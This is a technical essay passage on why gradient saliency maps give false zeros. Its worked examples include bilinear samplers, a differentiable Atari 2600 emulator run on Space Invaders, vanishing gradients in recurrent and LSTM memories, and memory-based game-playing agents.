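*Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2015) introduced a crop that has a gradient with respect to its location. A small network takes the picture as input and predicts a transformation, usually six numbers that describe how to shift, scale, rotate and skew it. A second step uses these numbers to calculate which point in the old picture to read for each pixel of the new one. These points usually fall between pixels, so a third step, the sampler, calculates the value to return for each point.

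The paper describes two samplers. One rounds the point to the nearest pixel and copies its value. The other, called bilinear, takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels. In each direction, a pixel at distance *d* from the point has weight max(0, 1 − *d*), so a pixel one or more columns away has no effect. Suppose pixels 0 to 3 have brightness 10, 40, 20 and 90, the numbers from the earlier lookup table, and the point is at 1.25. Rounding returns 40, and its gradient with respect to the location is zero. The bilinear sampler returns 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 35, and its gradient with respect to the location is the right-hand neighbour minus the left-hand one, 20 − 40 = −20.

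This gradient is good enough to train with. Earlier networks that cropped their input often had to learn where to look through reinforcement learning. Jaderberg and colleagues trained theirs by gradient descent, using only the correct class of each image. On rotated handwritten digits, adding the best version of their module to a convolutional network reduced the error rate from 1.2% to 0.7%.

The sampler's output has a corner at whole-numbered locations, so no single slope is correct there. At column 1, the output falls by 20 per column towards the right and by 30 per column towards the left. The gradient formula in the paper, taken literally, gives 40 at this point, because it counts the pixel at column 1 and neither of its neighbours. A programmer has to choose which side's slope to use. The choice hardly matters for learned crops, which almost never land exactly on a pixel, but it does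 matter for the objects in an old video game, which always do.

### How far a position gradient reaches

The bilinear sampler's gradient depends only on the pixels next to the point it reads. In the example above, extrapolating the slope of −20 at 1.25 gives 0 at column 3, where the actual value is 90. In a two-dimensional picture, the sampler uses the four nearest pixels, which Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019) call "extremely local" in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*. The problem is worst when a network shrinks a picture, because one step between neighbouring points in the new picture may span many pixels of the old one. The difference between two adjacent pixels is then a poor guide to the effect of such a step.

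Their sampler takes its slope from a wider area. Around each point it picks eight more at random, typically about one pixel of the *new* picture away, reads the brightness at each, and fits a flat surface through the results. This changes only the gradient, not the value at the original point. For the four pixels in the example, a straight line through all of them has a slope of 22. Starting from 35 at column 1.25, this slope predicts 73.5 at column 3, much closer to the actual value of 90 than the narrow slope's prediction. However, it also predicts a rise on the way to column 2, where the value falls to 20, which the narrow slope predicts correctly.

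The wider slope helped training. Jiang and colleagues put their sampler into an improved spatial transformer and trained it to classify images. Even without any shrinking, the error rate fell by 14.6% in relative terms, to 4.85%. It was 4.86% when the network shrank the picture by a factor of four, so shrinking no longer made much difference.

The same problem arises in computer graphics when people run a renderer backwards, adjusting the shapes and lights of a scene until the rendered picture matches a photograph. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026), a survey, describes the jumps at the visible edges of objects as a central challenge for this work. Some remedies blur the edges. Another, which *Elastic Triangle Splatting* (2026) mentions, leaves the picture unchanged and computes separate gradients at the edges.

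A gradient at an object's edges can still fail to show where the object should go. Mehta, Chandraker and Ramamoorthi (2025) illustrate this in *Locally Orderless Images for Optimization in Differentiable Rendering* with a disk that has to move sideways to match a target picture. The picture's gradient with respect to the disk's position is nonzero only at the disk's outline. If the disk and its target don't overlap, the gradient of the mismatch is zero, so it doesn't indicate which way the disk should move.

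The bar behaves in the same way. If the target bar starts at column 20 and the mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences in brightness, the mismatch is 6 wherever the first bar doesn't overlap the target, so the gradient is zero. Squaring the differences makes the gradient non-zero but no more helpful. At *x* = 4.3 it is −0.8, so gradient descent would move the bar right, but the gradient would also be −0.8 if the target were on the left. The sum of squares is smaller when the bar half-covers the pixels at its ends, so gradient descent moves the bar towards 4.5 regardless of where the target is.

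Blurring the picture spreads the gradient to more pixels. If each pixel takes the average of itself and the four pixels on either side, the gradient for the bar's position at pixel 10 rises from zero to 0.11. Blurring works for a single disk, but Mehta and colleagues explain that it often fails in realistic scenes because it averages away the objects' appearance and fine detail. As a result, the disks settle in the wrong places when there are several objects or noise.

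Their own method compares histograms of the brightness values around each pixel instead of the averages. In one test, they tried to move disks of known colours from random positions into a target arrangement. The remaining squared error was roughly 30% of the error with blurring for four disks, and about a sixteenth for 256 disks. These experiments measure the final result of a search, which is an easier standard than a saliency map has to meet. A search can recompute the gradient at each of hundreds of steps, while a map usually uses the gradient at a single point.

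### Testing explanations on a known machine

The rounded bar is easy to understand because all of its steps are visible. Maier and colleagues wanted the same certainty for something far more complicated. Researchers usually test explanation methods either on simple systems, such as decision trees, where the right explanation is obvious, or on deep networks, where nobody knows it. A computer is complicated, but its designers' documents specify every part of it.

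This argument goes slightly too far for false zeros. Anyone can expose a false zero in a trained network by intervening on the input and measuring the effect, without understanding the network. With a known machine, we can also explain the zero, and we can be sure when an input does not matter. Otherwise, being sure would require an intervention for every value in every situation.

The idea of using a games console comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated all 3,510 transistors in the Atari 2600's processor and studied it with methods neuroscientists use on brains. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game,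 but Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which a game may or may not need. The measured effects were real, but they didn't explain the machine on their own. This was clear only because engineers already knew how the chip worked.

Their simulation had no gradients and couldn't be used to test saliency maps, so Maier and colleagues rewrote the whole console in two programming systems that can compute gradients. Each version has an exact mode, which runs on whole numbers and bits like the original, and a differentiable mode. The differentiable mode performs the same steps but also supplies surrogate gradients, using the one-hot reads and straight-through estimators described earlier.

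To check the copies, they ran 64 games on both and on Xitari, the emulator that DeepMind released with its first well-known Atari-playing network. In every game, the console's 128 bytes of working memory matched in each of 30 frames without player input, and all 33,600 pixels of the screen matched in each of 60 frames with a fixed series of joystick actions. The Atari draws 60 frames per second, so this is a strict test of memory for half a second and of the screen for one second, after a standard start-up. There could still be mistakes in code that runs only later in a game, such as the code for a second level.

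One game looked different each time it ran because it used leftover memory contents as a source of random numbers, and Xitari filled that memory according to the time of day. The team first made the game repeatable by giving both emulators the same fixed starting value.

Two theorems relate the differentiable mode to the exact one. The first states that the two modes produce identical values at any temperature and gate sharpness. Both modes use the real instruction code to choose what to do next, each memory read returns the exact stored number, and the straight-through estimator returns the exact result of each branch. All quantities are whole numbers small enough for 32-bit arithmetic to represent exactly. If both modes start a step in the same state, they therefore end it in the same state, and they stay identical for the entire run. A saliency map from the differentiable mode thus describes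 the game as it was played, although the gradients are still surrogates.

The second theorem covers a fully softened console, in which the blurred values replace the exact ones. It limits the error of a single step to a constant times

255 × e^(−Δ/*T*) + e^(−*a*) + *r* × e^(−1/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature, *a* is the sharpness of the branch gates, *r* is the number of memory reads in the step, and Δ is the smallest lead that the correct instruction has over its rivals. All three terms vanish as the temperature falls and the sharpness rises. But errors can grow from one step to the next, so for a run of *N* steps the bound gains a factor of (*L*^*N* − 1) ÷ (*L* − 1), where *L* is the most by which one step can magnify an error. If *L* is 2, that factor exceeds a million after 20 steps. The theorem shows that the softened console approaches the real one as the softening disappears, but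 it gives little assurance about a long game at any practical setting.

### How the Atari places a sprite

Unlike most computers, the Atari 2600 doesn't have enough memory to hold a whole picture, so the game has to give the graphics chip the data for each line just before the television draws it. The chip can add five movable objects to the background. The most detailed are the two sprites, small figures with rows eight pixels wide.

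*Stella Programmer's Guide* (Wright, 1979), a manual for game programmers, explains how a program controls sprites. The program writes a colour code into one register and the eight bits of the sprite's next row into another. A 1 bit draws a pixel in the sprite's colour, and a 0 bit leaves the background. These inputs work like the brightness of the bar. If the graphics chip's choice of which object is in front stays fixed, each pixel's colour has an ordinary gradient with respect to the registers that supply it.

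The horizontal position works differently, because the program cannot set it by writing a number to a register. Instead, the program writes to a strobe register while the television's electron beam is sweeping across the line, and the sprite appears wherever the beam is at that moment. If the beam is 60 columns into the line, the sprite starts at column 60. The chip uses only the timing of the write and ignores the value written, so a saliency score of zero for that value is correct.

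Games need a way to turn a position into a delay. *Horizontal Positioning and Movement*, a message from a mailing list for Atari programmers, shows a common routine that waits for a new line to begin, counts a number down to zero in a loop, and then writes to the strobe register. A larger number makes the delay longer and puts the sprite further to the right. According to Wright, the positions a program can reach this way are 15 columns apart. A second register fills the gaps by shifting the sprite up to 7 columns to the left or 8 to the right.

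The loop can run three or four times, but not three and a half. A gradient with respect to the count would depend on what happens after a slightly longer delay, and the machine has no such state. The joystick input is also discrete, reaching the program as four bits, one for each direction. Each bit is 0 while the player is pushing that way and 1 otherwise. The player's signal passes through a bit, a branch in the program, a whole-numbered position and a moment in time before it affects the picture.

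### From the joystick to the cannon

In Space Invaders, the player uses the joystick to move a cannon left and right along the bottom of the screen. Maier and colleagues ran the original program in their console for 35 seconds from start-up and then computed the gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick. The gradient was exactly zero for every pixel, so a person who trusted this map would wrongly conclude that the joystick has no effect on the picture.

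The zero comes from the cannon's position being a whole number. Most of the console's other discrete steps, such as choosing an instruction, deciding which object is in front and picking the bit that lights a pixel, work like max-pooling. Each step selects one of several values, and the gradient can pass back through the selected value. The program doesn't copy a sprite's position to the screen, so the gradient has no path back to it.

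They then placed a bilinear sampler, like the one in spatial transformer networks, at the cannon's position. The new map for pushing right was non-zero only at the edges of the cannon, as the interpolated bar would lead us to expect. All of the gradient, in terms of total size, fell on the cannon. They also asked the reverse question, namely which joystick directions would move the cannon to the right. The results were:

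| Direction | With the sampler | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +35.7 | 0 |
| Left | −35.7 | 0 |
| Up | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 0 | 0 |

The signs and zeros are all correct, and they are the informative part because the scale of a surrogate gradient depends on the chosen substitute. The last two rows also show why a known machine is useful. Without the sampler, all four directions score zero, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two false zeros from the two true ones.

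The map's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Maier and colleagues knew which step was blocking the gradient and put the sampler there. Since the sampler made only the cannon's position differentiable, the map was unlikely to highlight anything else. The result confirms that the gradient gets from the joystick to the cannon's position with the right sign, but it doesn't show that someone who didn't know the wiring could use gradients to find the missing connection. That person would see a blank map and have no reason to suspect the cannon's position in particular.

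An intervention would have found the joystick's effect in two runs of the exact mode, one with the joystick pushed to the right and one without. Comparing the two pictures shows what moved, and holding the joystick for longer shows how far the cannon can go. The gradient map can't show how far the cannon can go, because it only extends to the pixels next to the cannon's edges. The gradient map does have an advantage when there are many inputs to test. When a graphics card ran thousands of copies of the console at once, computing gradients as well as the game reduced the speed by only about 5%.

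The evidence comes from one scene in one game, and Maier and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, not an evaluation of explanation methods. The experiment used no trained network, so the gradients explain the console, not a player's decisions. It shows that the most extreme kind of false zero occurs in a real program written long before anyone thought of computing its gradients, but it can't show how often this happens.

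Every Atari game, not just Space Invaders, places its sprites by timing, so the gradient for a sprite's column is always missing. Whether an input gets a false zero depends on what else it does. A byte that sets only a position will have a blank map, while a byte that also selects a colour may get a non-zero score for its effect on colour and still look far less important than it is.

### What softening does to the picture

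The supplement to the paper examines how temperature and gate sharpness affect the gradients and the game. In one demonstration, Maier and colleagues placed an invader using a soft gate that blends a left position with a right one. The gradient map shows two invader shapes, a negative one where the invader would disappear and a positive one where it would appear. Unlike the cannon's map, this map covers a jump between two separate places, because the gate connects them directly. Its strength varies with sharpness as the gate's slope did in the earlier example, and peaks near 6.

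Another demonstration used a softmax to choose the invader's column from a range of candidates, and averaged the pictures from 100 random draws at each of several temperatures. The columns had a standard deviation of about 1.3 pixels at the lowest temperature, rising to 3 and then 6 pixels at higher temperatures. A wider spread lets the gradient reach more distant columns. But even with a standard deviation of 6, few choices lie more than a dozen columns from the centre, and the screen is 160 columns wide.

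Without the straight-through estimator, softening can also disturb the game itself, as the earlier runs of Space Invaders at different temperatures showed. Maier and colleagues varied the gate sharpness in the same way. With the temperature held at 0.14, low enough for all memory reads to be correct, they recorded the first error in 3,000 instructions:

| Gate sharpness | First instruction that went wrong |
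|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 879 |
| 4 | 1,121 |
| 5 | 1,216 |
| 6 | none |

The limit at 6 comes from rounding. When a program branches to another address, a soft gate gives an address slightly short of the right one. The console rounds the result to a whole number, which corrects any error below one half. At a sharpness of 6, the gate falls short by 0.25% of the jump. The longest jump the processor allows is about 127 addresses, so the error is at most 0.31 and rounding always removes it. At a sharpness of 5, the gate falls short by 0.67%. The longest jump in Space Invaders is 122 addresses, so the error there is 0.82, and the program continues from the wrong address.

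Memory reads have a similar limit. A blurred read mixes in some of the neighbouring bytes, causing an error of at most about 510 × e^(−1/*T*), which stays below one half up to a temperature of about 0.144. Since neither limit depends on the game, Maier and colleagues recommend a sharpness of 6 and a temperature of 0.14, the softest settings at which rounding should correct every error. They confirmed this for 6,000 instructions each of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Slightly softer settings failed in only some games. For example, a sharpness of 5 failed in Space Invaders but not in Pong or Breakout.

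The failures can be hard to notice. In a 60-second run of Space Invaders with a sharpness of 5.5 and a temperature of 0.145, the game remained recognisable, but one column of invaders was missing. A blurred read had corrupted a sprite's position, while the rest of the program ran normally.

Some errors also took a long time to appear, because a blurred read is wrong only when the neighbouring bytes differ enough from the correct one, and the bytes change during the game. With a very sharp gate, the first wrong frame was frame 1 at a temperature of 0.1448, frame 194 at 0.1446, and frame 2,365, about 40 seconds into the game, at 0.1444. A comparison of the first 60 frames, like the one Maier and colleagues used to check the screen against Xitari, would have missed the errors at 0.1446 and 0.1444.

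## Inputs that act through memory

An input can affect a network's output long after it has disappeared. For example, a game may show a treasure only in the first frame, and the agent may have to find it a hundred frames later. A recurrent network can do this because it keeps a recurrent state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. At each time step, the network combines the previous state with the new input to compute the next state, which it also uses to produce an output.

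A saliency map of the current frame leaves out all the earlier ones. To score those too, software follows the chain rule back from the output through every intermediate state, a procedure known as backpropagation through time. If *h*(*t*) is the state at step *t* and *x*(*t*) is the input, the gradient of *h*(10) with respect to *x*(1) is

(slope of *h*(10) in *h*(9)) × … × (slope of *h*(2) in *h*(1)) × (slope of *h*(1) in *x*(1)).

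Each time step multiplies the gradient by another factor, which is a matrix if the state contains many numbers. Over many steps, factors below 1 can make the gradient vanish, and factors above 1 can make it explode. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013) describe these as the two widely known problems in training such networks in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*. As with other products of small factors, a vanishing gradient is a false zero only if the factors are larger somewhere between the input's current value and its replacement.

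### A unit that stores one bit

A single unit can show this. Let its state follow the rule

*h*(*t*) = tanh(2 × *h*(*t* − 1)),

and let the first input set the starting value *h*(0). From 0.1, the state goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles near 0.96. From −0.1 it goes through the same numbers with minus signs and settles near −0.96. The unit therefore remembers the sign of its first input indefinitely.

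The slope of each step is 2 × (1 − *h*(*t*)²), which is about 0.17 once the unit has settled. If the first input is 0.96, the gradient of *h*(10) with respect to it is about 0.17 to the tenth power, or 0.00000002. Based on this gradient, changing the first input to −0.96 should lower *h*(10) by less than a ten-millionth. The change actually lowers *h*(10) by 1.92, from 0.96 to −0.96.

Integrated gradients should correct this, because the function has no jumps, but they are hard to compute accurately in practice. Nearly all the slope between −0.96 and 0.96 lies in a narrow stretch around zero, where each factor is 2 and the gradient reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The correct score is 1.92. With a baseline of −0.96 and 50 steps along the path, one step lands exactly on zero and the score is about 39. With 51 steps, none lands close enough to zero and the score is about 0.002. Comparing the score with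 the change in output, the usual check, reveals both errors, but fixing them takes thousands of steps. Each extra time step of memory halves the width of the steep stretch and so doubles the number of path steps needed.

### Why robust memory hides its inputs

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (1994), Bengio, Simard and Frasconi studied units of this kind with further inputs added inside the tanh at every step. If the unit's weight on its own previous state is above 1, it has two stable values, and inputs below a critical size cannot flip its sign, however long they last. For a weight of 2, the critical size is about 0.53, and a steady input of −1 flips a positive unit in three steps.

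This resistance to noise makes the gradient vanish. To store a bit reliably, the network has to undo small disturbances, so each step must bring nearby states closer together. If a small disturbance shrinks to 17% of its size in one step, the slope of that step is 0.17, and the chain rule multiplies the gradient by this factor. Bengio and colleagues prove that as long as a network stores information robustly in this sense, the gradient with respect to its earlier state tends to zero as time passes. If the factors were above 1, small disturbances would grow and could push the network into the wrong stable state.

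They studied training, where the vanishing gradient makes it hard to learn what to store. In one test, the learning algorithm only had to find values for the first few inputs that would set such a unit correctly, and it failed more often as the sequences grew longer. They also point out that changing the weights might move the network to a better stable state without the gradient reflecting that possibility. The same is true of changing an early input, so the result is directly relevant to saliency maps.

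The theorem applies to networks that hold information by returning to a stable state or cycle, and Bengio and colleagues left the case of chaotic networks open. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio gave some units longer time scales, so that signals could cross the same interval in fewer steps. If a unit updates every ten steps, the gradient along a path across a hundred steps is a product of ten factors instead of a hundred. In their experiments, networks with more time scales learned long-term dependencies better.

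### Gates and linear recurrences

Most later designs change the factors themselves. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network stores numbers in cells and updates each one by the rule

new content = forget gate × old content + input gate × candidate.

The gates are sigmoids, with values between 0 and 1. Along the direct path from old content to new, each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate's value. After 100 steps, 37% of the gradient is left if that value stays at 0.99, but only about 0.003% if it stays at 0.9.

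However, the gates can saturate. Suppose a cell contains 1, the forget gate's logit is 6, and the current input adds to that logit. The gate's value is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.0025. Based on the gradient, lowering the logit by 12 should reduce the cell's content by 0.03. The actual reduction is 0.995, because the gate closes almost completely. The saliency map can therefore correctly show which input supplied the stored content but miss another input that could have deleted it.

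Linear recurrences have no nonlinear steps between one state and the next. The simplest one multiplies the old state by a constant and adds the new input. In the table below, the first input changes from 0.96 to −0.96 and all later inputs are zero.

| Memory | Factor per step | Gradient after ten steps | True change after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit unit | 0.17 | 0.00000002 | −1.92 |
| Linear, factor 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00098 | −0.0019 |
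| Linear, factor 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.67 |
| Running sum | 1 | 1 | −1.92 |

For the three linear memories, the gradient multiplied by the change in input exactly equals the true effect of that change. A tiny gradient through such a memory therefore means the memory retains almost nothing of the input. False zeros can still arise in the layers that process the picture before it enters the memory, or in those that turn the memory's state into a decision.

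The running sum keeps all the noise along with the inputs. If independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 enters at every step, the sum's error has a standard deviation of 1 after 100 steps. Disturbances as small as the noise at each step don't change the bit stored in the one-bit unit. Bengio and colleagues described this trade-off between resisting noise and preserving gradients.

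### Vanishing saliency in LSTMs

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) tested whether gates keep early inputs visible in a saliency map. They generated sequences of 100 time steps with 100 random numbers at each step. In one block of each sequence, they added 1 to the numbers for the first class and subtracted 1 for the second. A network had to classify each sequence after reading all of it, so a good map would highlight the block.

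The experiments compared LSTMs with a modified version that at every step receives a weighted average of all the inputs so far. This gives the gradient a direct path from the last step to each input. One measure adds up the differences between the saliency map and an ideal map, which has ones in the block and zeros elsewhere. It is scaled so that a blank map scores 1, and lower scores are better.

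| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM map | Modified network's accuracy | Modified network's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 1.006 | 100% | 0.914 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 1.003 | 100% | 0.891 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.985 | 100% | 0.903 |

The middle row shows a clear false zero. The LSTM could reach 98.6% accuracy only by using the block, but its map was no better than a blank one. The map also scored 0.000 on a second measure, which compares it with the sizes of the input numbers. The first row is weaker evidence because 53.4% accuracy is close to guessing, so the LSTM may really have ignored the early block. The same applies to three other data sets on which the LSTM scored 0.000. But another LSTM, which could use early evidence more easily because it also took the maximum of its states over time, reached 99.9% on the early block, and its map was still no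 better than a blank one.

The modified network's maps were better, but only by about a tenth on this scale. Adding the attention step also changes what the model computes, so its maps can't show which inputs the original LSTM used.

Ismail and colleagues also argue mathematically that LSTM gradients must vanish, but their simplified formula overstates the effect. It multiplies the gradient by the output gate and the slope of a tanh at every step. Because a cell passes its content directly to the next step, these two factors apply only once on that path, at the end. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.8 and a cell content of 1, their formula leaves about 10⁻⁴⁸ of the gradient after 100 steps, while the direct path leaves 0.12. Whether an LSTM's saliency vanishes therefore depends mostly on its learned forget gates, so the measurements are more informative than the derivation.

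In their test on brain scans, the networks had to identify which task a person was performing from a sequence of scans that continued into a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, but more than 70% of the inputs that the LSTM's map ranked in the top tenth came from that period. Removing this top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. Removing the top tenth in the modified network's map lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM's own map had missed inputs that the LSTM needed.

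### Memories that cut the gradient

In some agents the gradient is exactly zero because the designers block it. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that combines an LSTM with an episodic memory, a set of slots for past experiences. At each step the agent writes an encoding of the current picture and the LSTM's state into a slot. To read, it finds the stored entries most similar to its present situation and gives the LSTM a weighted average of their contents.

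When the agent writes to memory, a stop-gradient cuts the gradient to the stored picture encoding and LSTM state. Without it, every read would send gradients back into several earlier writes, and from there into everything the agent had read to make those writes, which would take too much computation. Faulkner and colleagues call their method "jumpy backpropagation" because it skips the steps between writing and reading. The method still trains the weights that help the agent search its memory.

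In one of their tasks, the agent has to return to a goal that it found earlier in the episode. Suppose it recalls the frame in which it first reached the goal and turns left as a result. The gradient of that decision with respect to the old frame is exactly zero through the episodic memory, however much the memory affects the decision. The total gradient can be nonzero, because the LSTM provides a second path from the old frame to the present. But a saliency map that includes this path measures only the frame's influence through the LSTM.

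A stop-gradient has no effect on the forward pass, so one can remove it when computing a saliency map and still explain the same agent. However, storing all the intermediate values of a long episode is difficult. Many recurrent agents block gradients in a similar way because their training code divides episodes into segments and treats the state at the start of each segment as a constant. A map made with that code assigns zero importance to every frame before the current segment.

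Removing a stop-gradient doesn't help if the agent decides what to remember through discrete actions. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gave agents an external memory and extra actions for writing to it. In one game, a force pulls the agent downwards until the agent presses a button, but the agent can't see whether the force is on. With one bit of memory, it can write a 1 after pressing the button and read the bit before deciding where to go.

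The stored bit is part of the agent's current input, so it gets a saliency score. The frame that led the agent to write the bit gets none, because choosing to write 0 or 1 is a discrete step, like those in a lookup, and gradients can't pass through it. The agent learns from rewards, and its training doesn't require a gradient across time steps. To trace the bit to its source, one has to find when the agent wrote it, change the frame the agent saw then, and run the agent again.

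Binary memories were hard for agents to control. Toro Icarte and colleagues had more success with a buffer of past observations, to which the agent can choose to add the current one. The buffer's contents are also part of the input, so a saliency map can show which pixels of a stored frame matter. Since the stored frame is an exact copy, one can transfer its scores to the original frame. These scores still omit the original frame's influence on the decision to store it, and the influence of frames the agent chose not to store.

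These memories can work better than recurrent ones. In two navigation tasks, agents with a buffer of six observations succeeded, while agents with LSTMs did no better than random. In two other tasks designed to test memory, buffers of three observations gave consistently good results, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor behaviour. An agent can thus make good use of an observation from long ago even if no gradient flows back to it.

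### Gradients that spread over the past

In more recent game-playing agents, gradients often reach far into the past, even when the past contains nothing useful. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents ten small games, each with a fully visible and a partly hidden version that follow the same rules. In Battleship, for example, the fully visible version shows every hit and miss so far, while the partly hidden version shows only the result for the square under the cursor. The partly hidden version of Navigator shows the treasure and the explosives only in the first frame.

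In the fully visible versions, the current frame contains everything needed to predict future rewards, so earlier frames should have no effect on the agent's estimates. The networks could easily have learned to ignore earlier frames, because each had a connection that bypassed its memory.

For each past frame, Wang and colleagues compute the gradient of the agent's current value estimates (the total future reward it expects from each action) with respect to every pixel. They square the size of this gradient and add up the results over all actions, so positive and negative effects can't cancel between actions. To compare many episodes, they define a recall density. If *G*(*t*) is the sum of the absolute pixel gradients for frame *t* over all actions, its share is

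*G*(*t*) ÷ (*G*(0) + *G*(1) + … + *G*(*n*)),

where *n* is the current frame. They then rescale each episode to run from 0 to 1 and average the shares.

They trained agents with seven kinds of memory:

- a standard gated network, the GRU, and a simplified version whose gates depend only on the current input
- a linear recurrence called the LRU
- a transformer, which can look back at earlier frames directly, and a linear version that compresses them into a fixed-size state
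- Gated Delta Nets, which correct stored values as new ones arrive
- a network that updates some of its own weights during the episode.

Wang and colleagues found that in the fully visible games, the gradients spread over earlier frames for every game and kind of memory they examined this way. A substantial share of the density fell in the first two-thirds of an episode. They call this "value smearing". It persisted with two other training algorithms and in a test where the network had to predict only the immediate reward. The gradients here reflect a real flaw in the network, which has learned to depend on frames it doesn't need.

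These results show that saliency doesn't have to vanish over time in a recurrent network, but the recall density gives only each frame's share of the total, not the strength of the gradients. Suppose *G* is 0.001 for the current frame and 0.0001 for each of 20 earlier frames. The earlier frames then have two-thirds of the density, although each one's gradient is a tenth of the current frame's. If all 21 values were a billion times smaller, the density would be the same. Saturation in the final layers, for instance, could shrink every gradient without changing the density.

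Interventions give a better idea of how large the effects are. Wang and colleagues recorded episodes, added noise to one past frame, and ran the network again on the altered recording. The later frames stayed the same, so any change in the final decision had to come through memory. In a pole-balancing game, noise in a single frame could still change the LRU agent's chosen action 50 and even 100 steps later.

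A noisy frame is unlike anything the agent saw in training, so part of the disruption could come from the layers that process the frame. A second test therefore shuffled the first few frames without altering them. This also changed the value estimates, including those of a transformer in the pole-balancing game. Since each frame was normal, the effect must have come from how the memory handled the sequence.

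Visible gradients together with lasting damage from noise fit the trade-off from 1994. A memory that suppressed such disturbances would be more reliable but would tend to have smaller gradients for past inputs. Making these agents more robust could therefore make their saliency maps less complete. This is only a prediction, since Wang and colleagues didn't train more robust agents, and the theorem concerns small disturbances around a stable state.

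In the fully visible versions of the paired games, agents did worse on average with each kind of memory than without any. Smearing may be one reason, but Wang and colleagues caution that they haven't proved it. Gated Delta Nets and the simplified GRU scored almost the same in the partly hidden games, at 0.469 and 0.471. Hiding part of the screen lowered the Gated Delta Nets score by 0.090 less than the GRU score, but adding memory lowered it by 0.091 more in the fully visible games.

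Wang and colleagues found non-zero scores for irrelevant frames, but they didn't compare each frame's gradient with the effect of replacing that frame. Their experiments therefore don't measure how often gradients miss a past frame that matters. The partly hidden Navigator could be used to test this, since the treasure's position appears only in the first frame. One could replace that frame with one from another layout, keep the rest of the recording, and see whether the agent's next move changes. If it does, a gradient near zero would understate the first frame's importance.

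## Agents that play from the screen or from console memory

A saliency map of a game-playing agent depends on which of the network's outputs it explains. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions of these outputs. A policy can assign a probability to each action. The state value estimates the total future reward from the present situation, and an action value estimates that total if the agent takes a particular action first. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs an action value for each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest. Actor-critic networks such as A3C and A2C output both a policy and a state value.

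Suppose an agent can move left or right. Let *s* be the score displayed on the screen and *b* the ball's position, from −1 on the right to 1 on the left. The network's output is 10*s* + 5*b* for left and 10*s* − 5*b* for right. With the ball at *b* = 1, the gradients are:

| Output | Gradient for the displayed score | Gradient for the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Value (or logit) of left | 10 | 5 |
| Value of left minus the average value | 0 | 5 |
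| Probability of left after a softmax | 0 | 0.00045 |
| Action taken | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for the displayed score are correct, because the score raises both outputs equally and can't affect the choice. The last two entries for the ball are misleading. Moving the ball to *b* = −1 changes the action and lowers the probability of left from 0.99995 to 0.00005.

The second row shows the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the average action. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) found that this distinction matters in real games. For a DQN playing Ms. Pac-Man, most of the methods tested often highlighted the displayed score, which is a strong indicator of the state value. The only method that isolates the choice of action didn't highlight the score in any of the maps examined.

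### Brightness and movement

A screen agent takes pixels as input, so a gradient map shows how the agent's output would change if a single pixel got slightly brighter or darker. Objects in a game seldom change the screen that way. When a ball moves, it keeps its brightness, but some pixels darken and others brighten at the same time.

Suppose a one-pixel ball of brightness 1 is in column 5 of an otherwise black row, and the network outputs the average column number, weighted by brightness. The gradient with respect to the pixel in column *k* is *k* − 5. It is zero at the ball, as it was in the middle of the bar in the earlier example, although the ball's position determines the whole output.

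We can still use the gradient to predict the effect of moving the ball. Moving it to column 6 removes a brightness of 1 from column 5, where the gradient is 0, and adds it to column 6, where the gradient is 1. The predicted change in the output is therefore −1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is exactly right. This is the same formula as for swapping words, with pixels in place of the coordinates of a word's vector.

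For an object with soft edges, we can estimate the effect of a small move without drawing the new picture. If the object moves right by δ columns, the brightness at each pixel changes by about −δ times its spatial derivative, which is the slope of the brightness from left to right. The estimate is then

change in output ≈ −δ × the sum over all pixels of (gradient × slope of the brightness).

The table applies this to a blurry ball, using half the difference between a pixel's two neighbours as the slope.

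| Column | Brightness | Slope of the brightness | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

The products add up to −1, so moving the ball one column to the right should raise the output by 1, and it does. For a vertical move, we use vertical slopes instead. We score one object on a plain background by adding up only the products at the pixels on and around it.

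The estimate can fail when the network uses thresholds. Suppose each column has a detector, ReLU(2 × brightness − 1), and the output is the sum of the detectors' values, each multiplied by its column number. A ball at column 3 gives an output of 3. The gradient is 6 at column 3 and zero in every dark column, because the detectors there are off. The estimate for moving the ball to column 4 is −6, but the output rises by 1. Averaging the gradient as the ball fades out at column 3 and fades in at column 4 corrects the error. However, running the network once with the ball moved gives the answer directly, so the estimate is useful mainly for screening many possible moves.

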